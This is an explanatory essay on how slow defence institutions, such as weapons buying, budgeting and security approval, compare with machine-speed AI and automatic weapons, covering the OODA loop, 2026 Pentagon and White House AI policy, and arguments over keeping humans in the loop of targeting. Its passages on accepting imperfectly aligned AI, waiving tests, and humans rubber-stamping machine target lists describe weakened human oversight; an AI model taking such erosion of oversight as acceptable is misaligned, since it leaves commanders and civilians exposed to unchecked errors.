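# Human-speed government and machine-speed AI in defence

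## How long defence decisions take: buying, planning and firing

Governments and armed forces make defence decisions over periods ranging from seconds to years. A major American weapons programme takes just over twelve years on average to get from its formal start to a first usable delivery, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. Once a warship's crew has switched a radar-guided gun to automatic, it can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire within seconds, without anyone approving the shot.

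The gun works at machine speed, meaning that software senses, chooses and acts without a person's approval in between. The weapons programme moves at human speed, the pace of any process that waits for a person or a committee to decide. Artificial intelligence has widened the gap between the two, because developers can update an AI system in weeks and software can now do tasks that used to wait for a human analyst, such as picking out vehicles in drone video. Officials, officers and scholars disagree about how to respond. Some want faster institutions, some would let machines make certain decisions outright, and others defend slow checks, arguing that they prevent mistakes.

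### Three decision cycles

A decision cycle runs from noticing something to acting on it, including every approval in between. Arguments about speed in defence often confuse three of these cycles, which are buying, planning and firing. Figures such as twelve years and a few seconds measure different activities.

Acquisition, the government process of specifying, funding, contracting for, testing and fielding a military system, takes years. Planning and targeting, in which staffs work out where forces should go and what they should strike, take hours to days. American air headquarters usually spend about three days turning a commander's guidance into one day's list of missions, though they can redirect an aircraft to an unexpected target much faster. Engagement, the use of a weapon against a particular target, takes seconds to minutes. Responses to a cyberattack need to be similarly fast,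 since malicious code can spread across a network before an analyst has read the alert.

Buying, planning and firing decisions all affect how a warship defends itself against a missile attack. Years before the attack, the navy decides what the ship's defensive gun must be able to hit, then buys and tests it. In the days before the ship enters dangerous water, staff officers estimate which missiles the enemy might fire, senior commanders issue rules of engagement (orders on when a crew may use force), and the captain decides whether to put the gun in automatic mode. When a missile appears, the crew may have a minute and a half to respond.

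Speeding up one cycle can leave the others unchanged. Faster contracting doesn't give the crew more seconds to react, and an automatic gun doesn't get the ship a better radar any sooner. But the slow cycles limit what the fast one can do. The gun fires only at objects that match criteria its engineers wrote, its testers checked and its captain switched on, so people made the decision earlier and in general terms. If the enemy then introduces a missile that flies in a way the software does not recognise, a fast reaction is of little use, and the ship depends on how soon the navy can write, test and install an update.

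### How the United States buys a weapon

American defence acquisition has six steps: requirement, budget, contract, test, security approval and fielding. The steps overlap, and a large programme repeats some of them, so adding up their durations does not give the total time.

A military service first writes down what the new system must do. This step is meant to stop the services from paying for equipment that nobody needs, duplicates something else or cannot work with the rest of the force. For two decades, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) checked these documents on behalf of all the services. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and his co-author Dan Patt wrote that a requirement could spend more than 800 days in JCIDS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons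 Development*. Both men opposed the process, and their figure describes how long it could take, which may be much longer than it usually took. The Pentagon moved to abolish JCIDS in August 2025. One person cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) welcomed the speed but wondered whether it would be in the right direction.

The programme then needs money, which the Pentagon budgets through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara introduced an earlier form of it in 1961. Planners set priorities, and each service drafts a five-year spending plan. Budget staff turn the first year of that plan into a request, which normally goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February. A cycle typically begins more than two years before the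 year of spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), so work on a budget for money that becomes available in October 2027 would typically have started before October 2025.

That wait has a purpose. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress set up to review the process, credits PPBE with giving many parties a voice, producing proposals that officials can defend before Congress, and making leaders consider costs several years ahead. After more than 400 interviews, the commission also listed a lack of agility among the most consistent complaints. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it keeps the government running on a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which generally forbids new projects, so a programme that has already waited two years for its first money has to wait longer. According to Breaking Defense,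 the commission warned that this timetable can keep the Pentagon from buying software and AI as fast as companies release them.

Once the Pentagon expects funding, it asks companies for offers, compares them, negotiates and signs a contract. The rules for this process protect competition, openness and small firms' chances of winning work. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time from the request for offers to the signature. For contracts worth $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days in 2019 to 255 days in 2022. For smaller contracts above $250,000, it fell from 36 days to 29 over the same period. The full wait is longer because these figures exclude the planning before the request.

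The contractor designs and builds the system, and the Pentagon tests it. Developmental tests look for faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system under conditions close to combat. Cybersecurity has its own sequence of tests, which ends with testers attacking the system while a trained unit operates it. Because testing overlaps with design and production, it has no single duration to compare with the contract figures. A GAO official said in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) that problems with testing had persisted across administrations for 35 years.

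Software also needs an authority to operate, the formal security approval required before it may run on an official network. Staff classify the system by the harm a breach would do, then choose and install safeguards to match. Assessors check the safeguards, and a designated official signs to accept the remaining risk. Porchia, Finkenstadt and Wilson (2025) point out in *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* that many of the new technologies the Pentagon wants include software that has to connect to a government network. The approval process therefore delays many technologies besides office programs.

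Figures for how long software approval takes are imprecise. Katie Arrington, the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said in April 2025 that it took "months or years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authority to Operate*. In MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*, a Department of Agriculture official put the federal average at 210 days and his own department's quickest cases at two months. The Pentagon's average may differ. Hunt (2025), in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it*, calls the principles of the process sound and blames the way the Pentagon applies them. *Outpaced*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, traces the largest loss of time to the first half of the process, which reformers have barely changed in more than a decade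 of trying. In April 2025 Arrington signed the memo behind the DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), and that September the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, meant to replace the older approval framework. CSET includes the construct among the reforms it analyses.

Fielding is the last step, and its first milestone is initial operational capability, when some units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. GAO measures delivery time up to this point. Of the 75 major programmes in its 2026 review, 43 had reached it, after an average of 132 months, or eleven years. Another 17 expected to take an average of 149 months, and the remaining 15 had no date or a classified one. The 60 programmes with dates average about 137 months, so the headline figure of just over twelve years is closer to the forecasts than to the average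 for programmes that have reached the milestone. GAO still expects the headline figure to rise, because it omits six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of which have had long delays.

The average also covers only the most expensive purchases, such as submarines and aircraft carriers. These are generally programmes that will spend more than $1 billion on research and testing or more than $4.5 billion on procurement. The Pentagon has quicker routes for other things, including one for rapid prototyping and fielding, with a five-year target, and one for software. O'Hearn and Smith (2026) explain in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* that a programme on the software route must show, within a year of first committing development money, that its product works for real users. They say the older procedures, with their rare and large reviews, suited factories,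 while software needs frequent feedback from users. OCX, the control system for newer GPS satellites, is a software-heavy project that went badly. It had been in development for more than 13 years, at a cost of over $7 billion, when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended in late 2025 that the Pentagon cancel it.

Added together, 800 days for the requirement, two years for the budget, 255 days for a large contract and 210 days for security approval come to about five and a half years, which is a rough estimate of how much of the twelve years is administration. It may be too high, because the steps overlap and much of the requirement work comes before GAO starts counting, or too low, because big programmes sign several contracts and pass internal reviews that the sum leaves out. Still, it leaves more than half of the time for designing, building and testing, and programme offices told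 GAO that immature technology, software faults and poor test results were among their reasons for delay. Faster administration would therefore help, but could not by itself cut twelve years to two.

### One air-defence engagement, step by step

An engagement leaves no time for any of this. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies five metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is twenty metres up. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 27 kilometres away (the usual approximation for radar, with heights in metres, is 4.1 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.5 kilometres). The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 40 seconds at 700 metres per second. A close-in gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres has the slower missile in range for five seconds and the faster one for about two.

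John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, supplied the best-known model of what happens in that time. His OODA loop has four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the first step, the ship's radar picks up a fast, low contact. Officers then orient themselves by working out what the contact is from its speed, height and course, whether it answers a friendly identification signal, and what they know about the traffic nearby. They decide whether to fire, jam the missile's guidance or wait, and then they act. The radar shows whether the missile is still coming, and the loop starts again. Boyd gave most weight to orientation, because what people already believe shapes what they notice and which options occur to them. A crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker may carry out the remaining steps quickly and well, and shoot down civilians as a result.

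The kill chain describes much of the same process as Boyd's loop, but it lists the tasks one side must complete, whereas the loop applies to anyone who has to decide, including the enemy. In the US Air Force's version the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The ship's defenders find the contact, fix its position, track its movement, assign a weapon to it, fire, and check whether they hit. A failure at any step spoils the shot. On a ship, a single gun mounting can carry out every step. Against a missile launcher hundreds of kilometres inland, a satellite might find the target, a drone track it, a headquarters approve the strike and an aircraft carry it out, and much of the time is then spent passing information between them.

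With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. On the ship, this means software recommends a weapon and an officer presses a button for every shot. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless the officer, who is watching the same display, stops it. The difference matters more when there is less time. An officer with 90 seconds and one incoming missile has time to approve an interceptor, a defensive missile with a longer reach than the gun. If four fast missiles arrive together, the officer has 40 seconds to give four approvals. Once a missile is within the gun's reach, a supervisor has between two and five seconds to spot a mistake and halt the firing, so the captain's earlier choice of mode is the more useful human decision.

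Navies and armies accepted this arrangement long before the present interest in AI. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its Phalanx gun, which has its own search and tracking radar and can run the whole kill chain unaided. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, followed in 1983 with an automatic mode for launching interceptors. The Army's Patriot air-defence batteries, from the same decade, also have an automatic mode. Machine-speed action has traditionally had a narrow use. The targets are mostly missiles and aircraft closing on the defender, the criteria are things a radar can measure, and a crew sits close by. Software that recognises vehicles or people in images could fill the same role in an attack on land, where telling a fighter from a bystander is much harder than measuring speed and height.

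The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system already covers a gun in automatic mode, even if a supervisor can stop it. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on such weapons, applies the term to a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues add that no definition is universally accepted and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. For example, a weapon may steer itself but still need a person's approval to fire.

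### Where the vocabulary of speed came from

The slogans in this debate come from different cycles, and people who borrow them do not always notice. Boyd began with fighter combat. He had flown the F-86 in the Korean War, and he attributed its success against the Soviet-built MiG-15 partly to a better view from the cockpit and controls that let the pilot switch manoeuvres faster. In *Patterns of Conflict*, a briefing he revised for years from the 1970s on, he extended the idea to war in general, arguing that to win, a force should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, "get inside" the adversary's loop. The aim is to be fast enough relative to opponents that they are reacting to a situation that has already changed. A side that acts fast on a wrong picture of the situation gains nothing. Boyd drew the full loop only in the mid-1990s, in *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.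 His diagram includes feedback between the steps, while most later versions show a plain circle.

"Speed of relevance" is mainly a phrase about buying. Defense Secretary James Mattis popularised it in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which promised to "deliver performance at the speed of relevance" and argued that the advantage goes to the country that uses a technology best, regardless of who invents it first. The Pentagon has since written the phrase into Directive 5000.01, its basic acquisition policy, as GAO notes. In The Atlantic's *The Forgotten Element of Strategy*, a former White House official who helped write the 2017 National Security Strategy extends the phrase to mines, shipyards and immigration offices, and contrasts their pace with the 16 months it took to build the Pentagon. Nobody who uses the phrase attaches a number to it, and any number would soon be out of date because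 the speed needed depends on what a rival is doing.

"Hyperwar" belongs to the engagement end of the scale. John Warden, an Air Force planner, used the word in the early 1990s for the air campaign against Iraq, in which stealth aircraft and precise bombs hit many targets almost at once, following plans that people had drawn up beforehand. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, who runs an AI company, gave it its current meaning in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. They applied Boyd's OODA loop, a model of how people think under pressure, to a conflict in which machines do most of the thinking, human decisions have almost disappeared from the loop, and responses come nearly at once.

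## The case for faster institutions

Allen and Husain wrote about machines that outpace people in combat. Many reformers worry about an earlier delay, the years a government takes to get a good machine to soldiers. These reformers believe that companies already sell much of the technology and that the delay comes from the institution that buys it.

### Why slow purchases arrive out of date

Advocates of faster institutions start with how quickly AI models replace one another. Between September 2024 and April 2025, four models in turn set the record on the research group Epoch AI's index among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An office that picked the first of them on its release day and then waited the federal average of 210 days for security approval would have switched it on in April 2025, when two better models were already out and a third was six days away.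 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the lead changes every month and maybe every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Enemies adapt as well, for example by jamming a drone's radio link or putting out decoys. In the Ukraine war, Russian engineers can answer a new threat within weeks, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article (Ruzic, 2026). Suppose the enemy changes its jamming every 12 weeks. A force that needs eight weeks to field a fix has working equipment for four weeks in every 12, and a force that needs four weeks has it for eight. A force that needs 12 weeks or more is always fixing the previous problem. Cutting the delay from eight weeks to four doubles the useful time, whereas cutting it from ten years to five gains nothing.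 The case for speed is therefore strongest for updates to equipment already in service, provided the military can make them without reopening the whole purchase.

A system built to requirements set years earlier may be obsolete when it arrives, and until then soldiers keep using whatever it was supposed to replace. Officials easily overlook the harm done by such delays because nobody in particular has to explain it, whereas someone who approves a product that fails has to explain the failure. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to change this in January 2026, when he said the Pentagon would treat barriers to security approval, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* is the official account of the speech.

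Nadia Schadlow, a former White House official, had already made a more general case in her essay for The Atlantic, which took "speed of relevance" beyond defence. The 2017 National Security Strategy listed priorities but set no dates for meeting them and no way to track how long they took. She wants planners to treat time as an input, like money and staff, so that each promise comes with a date and an account of the laws, rules and funding gaps in its way. One of her models is Leslie Groves, who supervised the building of the Pentagon and then ran the Manhattan Project. He demanded a decision within 24 hours or an explanation. Another is the Minuteman II missile. The Air Force started looking for a new guidance computer for it in the autumn of 1962 and had test-fired the first missile by the end of 1964.

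Schadlow attributes the success of her examples to steady funding, freedom to hire and thinner regulation. But she chose successes, so her examples can't be used to estimate how often fast programmes of the same period failed. She also counts well over 150 earlier efforts to improve how the Pentagon buys things. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still found 13 barriers to innovation inside the department, so the diagnosis is not new or specific to one administration. Given this history, reformers have to explain why the next attempt would go better.

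### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth made the argument official policy on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum on AI from the Department of War (2026), as the US government has called the Pentagon since late 2025. It was the department's third AI strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, so an imperfectly aligned system might work well and still do the wrong thing. Hegseth tells the department that it must accept this judgement, but he does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

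The most concrete order concerns new models. Hegseth wants the latest ones in use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The job went to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, as Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports. Thirty days is a seventh of the 210-day average for security approval, so the office cannot meet the target by asking approvers to work a little harder. It would have to approve the surrounding system once and then let new models into it with a much shorter check, or accept approvals that another office has already given. Hegseth asks for the second of these by name, under the term "reciprocity". (ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's approved tools for unclassified work in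 August 2026 only "after months of security testing", according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, although a first installation should take longer than an update.)

When a rule obstructs a project, its team can appeal to a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning the department's own rules, and can escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. It cannot waive requirements set by Congress, such as operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production. Many other safeguards are only departmental policy, so on a plain reading the board can waive them. Besides hiring and contracting rules, which mostly serve other purposes, Hegseth's list of likely "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification and security approval, which exist to find faults.

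He also required any office that refuses the CDAO's request for data to explain the refusal to Michael within seven days, much as Groves's staff had to explain a late decision. Previously, the person asking for data had to argue for access, and whoever held the data could block the request by doing nothing.

Hegseth told the CDAO to set measures of "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" (how long a process takes from start to finish) for the leading projects and to report on them every month. The CDAO will also measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and those results will largely determine which systems get more money. The memo does not require a matching count of errors or accidents, so managers whose budgets depend on speed and use have more reason to hurry than to look for faults.

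Seven "pace-setting projects" come first. Each has a single accountable leader, reports monthly and had six months to show something to its future users. Their aims involve quite different kinds of speed:

- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years", which is conceivable for a software change but not for a new missile.
- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with AI and against it. In January 2026, troops in Florida sent four small drones, some of them carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026).
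- **Ender's Foundry** develops simulations of combat against enemies who use AI.
- **Agent Network** uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, to monitor incoming information and offer commanders options within seconds.
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models, and had 1.2 million users by April 2026.
- **Enterprise Agents** is a guide to building agents for office work.
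- **Project Grant** would move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". The Pentagon has not explained publicly what this involves.

### What NSPM-11 adds

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies should give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should fit commercial or open-source systems to their own work and draw on a range of suppliers. Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in leading models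 from several companies.

The interest in several suppliers follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the one company whose models it had relied on. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected the terms, declared the company a supply-chain risk and began moving its classified work to other models. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake in any case, because that model might have fallen behind. The dispute is the likely background to the assurance pillar's requirement that agencies make sure no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on.

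The rest of the assurance pillar puts more emphasis on checking than Hegseth's memo did. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. Trump's order defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Hegseth's January memo told the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment, while Trump's June order requires it to assure steerability. These instructions are compatible if assurance doesn't require perfection, but neither document sets a threshold. NSPM-11 did set a 120-day deadline for standard testing methods and called for an AI test range. Good standard methods could save time as well as catch faults, because each office would no longer have to invent its own.

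Accountability, the last pillar, forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for enforcing these limits. Their accountability must keep pace with changes in AI. The order does not explain how a commander should answer for software that may be replaced every month, after the tests the commander relied on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting fast adoption first. That description fits the first two pillars better than the last two. The order also asks for an update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

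### Cost per effect and time to field a change

Branko Ruzic, a defence analyst and combat veteran who advises European defence ministries, thinks American procurement measures the wrong things. It rewards accuracy, reliability and complete paperwork, all of which a programme can demonstrate in peacetime. He would give more weight to how much a result costs, how long a change takes to reach the troops, and how fast factories can produce more. He believes Russia learned to judge weapons this way because sanctions left it little choice, and that China is adopting the same approach voluntarily.

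His main measure is cost per effect, the total cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results, such as targets destroyed. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target. A loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, costs $30,000 and destroys one target, so its cost per target is a tenth of the Reaper's. Repeating the calculation every year would show whether the enemy has found a countermeasure, because the cost per effect would rise.

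The example also shows that the result depends heavily on what is counted. Ruzic defines the measure by total programme cost but uses purchase prices, which leave out the Reaper's missiles and crew and the reconnaissance drone that may guide the munition. If one munition in four misses, its cost per target rises from $30,000 to $40,000. A Reaper that lasted long enough to destroy 1,000 targets would match the original $30,000. The ratio also counts a lorry and an air-defence radar equally unless someone weights them, and a strike on the wrong people adds nothing to the cost. The measure could expose waste if used alongside accuracy and reliability, but it would be a poor replacement for them. Ruzic wants programmes to report both, with cost per effect as the primary measure.

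He compares Western programmes that take five to ten years with rivals that adapt in six to 18 months. The first figure is mostly the time needed to develop and buy a new system, and the second is the time needed to change an existing one. Comparing Western updates with Russian updates would be fairer and might show a smaller gap. His proposal to record how long it takes to field a change would, however, provide the figures for that comparison.

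Ruzic proposes five reforms, and says that they need neither new laws nor a bigger budget:

1. The Pentagon would sign standing agreements with Ukraine and other allies at war to try out AI systems in combat, with ethics boards that decide within 72 hours instead of six months.
2. Programme managers would report cost per effect beside the usual measures of performance.
3. Emergency buying routes would become permanent, with development limited to 12 months and production increasing only after a system has proved itself in battle.
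4. Major programmes would set aside 1 to 2 per cent of their budgets for research on gaps that combat has revealed, or $100 million to $200 million in a $10 billion programme.
5. Contracts would pay for confirmed results instead of engineering hours or units delivered.

The second and fifth reforms need combat data that only the first would supply regularly, so the order matters. If no ally is fighting a suitable war, or the ally will not share its data, the Pentagon would have little data for its calculations. Paying contractors by confirmed results also gives them a reason to inflate their counts, so someone independent would have to confirm them. Ruzic is more cautious about whether other countries can copy Ukraine's own system, which can turn commercial technology into combat equipment within weeks. He thinks they can borrow parts of it, such as engineers who work beside the troops, but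 cannot reproduce the whole without a comparable threat to their survival.

### Faster buying with a person still approving strikes

A government can buy military technology faster without letting a machine decide whom to attack. A navy could update the recognition software on its ships every month and still have an officer approve every interceptor. Slow procurement also doesn't ensure that a person approves each shot. The Phalanx gun has fired without individual approval since the 1980s, under an acquisition system that reformers consider hopelessly slow.

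The Pentagon says Agent Network's agents make no targeting or strike decisions, and Cameron Stanley, who runs the office in charge, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Ruzic's test beds likewise keep "meaningful human oversight", though he lists human approval among the features that make the Western approach slow.

In practice, it can be hard to separate speeding up institutions from removing human approval. Hegseth's memo uses operational cycle time as a measure, and a person's approval adds to it. Once a project leader has cut the waiting time for data and software, that approval may be the longest step left. The case for faster institutions does not require removing it, but the measure alone gives no reason to keep it.

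### What would have to be true

The case for faster institutions depends on institutions causing much of the delay. They may not for a warship or an aircraft, since design, construction and testing seem to take most of the time. The case is stronger for software, because the product often exists before the government starts to buy it.

Newer models must also help with the work. One American official told Vincent that a job that takes 20 minutes on a home computer with a paid commercial model would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the official mostly blamed limited access, because GenAI.mil could not be connected to other programs, read an inbox or let the official build agents. If that experience is typical, connecting the existing model properly to officials' other software would help more than providing a newer model every 30 days.

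The case for faster institutions requires that rivals adapt quickly enough for the difference to matter in a war, and that the checks reformers want to shorten prevent less harm than the delay causes. Say a check takes *d* days, each day of delay does harm *v*, and skipping the check raises the chance of a serious failure by *p*, with harm *H* if it happens. Skipping the check is worthwhile only when *d* × *v* is greater than *p* × *H*. *H* is small for a program that drafts routine letters, but it may be enormous for software that picks targets across a whole fleet, because one fault can appear everywhere at once. Hegseth's claim about imperfect alignment could therefore be right about some systems and badly wrong about others, and the Barrier Removal Board would need to make the comparison check by check.

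Faster checking also requires staff. In February 2026 the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

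## The case for letting machines decide where people are too slow

Better buying rules could bring a new AI system to a headquarters in weeks, but waiting for an officer to approve its recommendations might then take up most of each decision cycle. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, a May 2026 opinion essay in the national-security news site The Cipher Brief, argues that the AI tools that help analysts sort alerts and draft plans are good and getting better. But it also argues that as long as a person handles the "decide" step of the OODA loop, the cycle runs at "augmented human speed", and an enemy who removes the person could act many times faster.

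The author wants people to keep making most defence decisions, including those in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel. The argument for letting machines decide applies to a smaller class of decisions, in which the difference in speed between attacker and defender increasingly determines who wins.

### Where the ceiling lies

Simple arithmetic shows how low the ceiling can be. Suppose a person's decision takes up a share *h* of the cycle and software makes everything else *k* times faster. The whole cycle then speeds up by

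1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

As the software improves, (1 − *h*)/*k* shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/*h* but never exceeds it. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a job that can run at the same time.

In an invented example, a targeting cycle takes 20 minutes and an officer's decision takes two of them, so *h* is 0.1. Software does the other 18 minutes of work 100 times faster, in 10.8 seconds. The cycle now takes two minutes and 10.8 seconds, which is about 9.2 times faster than before, and the officer's decision accounts for 92 per cent of it. Making the software another ten times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 9.9. Removing the officer's decision instead would cut the cycle to 10.8 seconds, about 111 times faster than the original.

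An officer who could decide in one minute instead of two would make the cycle about 17 times faster, a bigger gain than any software improvement could bring. A clearer display might save that minute safely, but the officer might also save it by thinking less, and the formula would give the same result in both cases.

The ceiling applies to a single decision, but a war requires many at once. In the invented example, software that finishes a recommendation every 10.8 seconds produces 333 an hour, while the officer can decide on only 30. Twelve officers could keep up, though each recommendation would still wait two minutes. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, doubted in 2024 that the extra officers would be available, because in heavy fighting everyone would need help at the same time. They also expected delays to compound, as each late approval made the next recommendation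 more out of date.

Hill and Gerras predict that people facing such a backlog will improvise. They may bundle many recommendations into one approval, accept the machine's advice without reading it, or change the settings so that fewer decisions come to them. Each of these passes decisions to the machine while a person remains formally in charge. The rest of the system still relies on checks that people no longer make, so a small error can spread through it before anyone notices.

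### The reviewer's dilemma

The argument in the Cipher Brief essay depends on whether the person in the loop redoes the machine's work, because redoing it removes most of the gain in speed and not redoing it removes most of the safeguard.

An officer may have to review a list of targets that software has drawn from intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's movements. The officer has no time to read all that material but can check whether the targets look roughly as expected. The author values this check because some machine mistakes are obvious to a person and the corrections help to train the system. But the check cannot show that the reasoning behind a plausible target was sound. The author cites press reports about Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. Hill and Gerras quote one user who spent 20 seconds on each target.

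The dilemma is weaker for tasks where checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. Software might search hours of drone video for a particular lorry, and a person could see from one frame that it had found an ambulance instead. The dilemma applies fully when judging an answer takes the same evidence as producing it, as when software infers from phone records that someone is a fighter.

More time does not help much when reviewers lack the skill to understand what they are reviewing. Pentagon rules restrict foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter code changes on behalf of engineers in China. The escorts often did not understand the changes, according to a 2025 ProPublica investigation cited in the essay.

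A review that is only a formality slows the system without adding protection. The author therefore offers two honest choices. A military can make the review genuine by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or it can admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly. In the second case, more of the responsibility falls on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system may do. The author calls the work of companies that build such systems essential, but says their responsibility doesn't end at delivery.

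Other writers start from the same weakness and reach different conclusions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counts rubber-stamping among the dangers of autonomous weapons in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want developers to design AI agents around what their overseers need in order to think critically. The dilemma shows that an empty review is a bad arrangement. Anyone arguing for delegation must also show that a genuine review would take too long and that the machine is good enough to do without it.

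### Reversible and contained actions

The author objects to always requiring a human in the loop because this treats very different actions alike. Better rules would consider whether an action is reversible, whether its effects are contained, and how broad its consequences are. Fixing a software flaw on an isolated computer is near one extreme, and choosing people to kill is at the other.

The essay does not define "reversible" or "contained", but an action can reasonably be called reversible if people can restore the earlier state with tolerable effort and loss, and contained if its effects stay where the decision-maker intended. A patch on an isolated computer is both, because engineers can reinstall the old version and no other machine depends on it. The same patch sent to every computer in a defence ministry may still be reversible, but a fault in it would spread widely. Sinking an unmanned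 target boat on an empty firing range is irreversible but contained. A strike on a missile launcher in another country is neither reversible nor contained, since nobody can revive the crew or control how their government responds.

An action can also stop being reversible just when speed becomes valuable. Engineers might need an hour to undo a bad patch on an air-defence radar. That delay does little harm on a quiet day, but during an attack it could lead to the loss of the base.

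The author begins with cyber defence, where a mistake is more likely to disable a network than to kill someone and where attackers now exploit some newly published flaws within hours. A 2026 essay published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics professionals, adds that an attacker can generate thousands of phishing campaigns and variants of malicious code for pennies, while a defender who insists on human approval uses scarce staff time on each response.

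Even so, the author concedes that the evidence needed to trust most of the autonomous systems that militaries are fielding or considering does not exist yet. It would have to come from tests, deliberate attempts to make the systems fail, trials under realistic conditions and a record of good behaviour across the situations they will meet. The argument therefore supports gathering that evidence more than it supports delegating most decisions now. The testers and approvers who would do this work are the same people whose procedures Hegseth's January memo listed as likely "blockers". If a military cut its tests to field autonomous systems sooner, it would have less reason to let them act alone.

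### The precedent of missile defence

Militaries accepted this kind of delegation decades ago for incoming missiles, whose flight time limits how long people have to respond. An officer with 40 seconds to approve four interceptors may give the last approvals too late, because the interceptors also need time to fly. An enemy can exploit this by firing more missiles. An automatic mode removes the wait for each approval, although the radar, the launchers and the number of interceptors on board still limit the defence.

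Waiting can also kill people. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode and never fired.

Cheap drones create the same problem on land. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* says both sides in the American and Israeli war with Iran used thousands of these partly autonomous attack drones, more than people can realistically track and authorise in time.

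Shooting something down to defend a ship is irreversible, so a rule that allowed machines only reversible actions would forbid the one use of machine speed that navies have accepted for 40 years. They accepted it because a missile strike on the ship is also irreversible. A sensible rule compares the harm from a wrong action with the harm from waiting.

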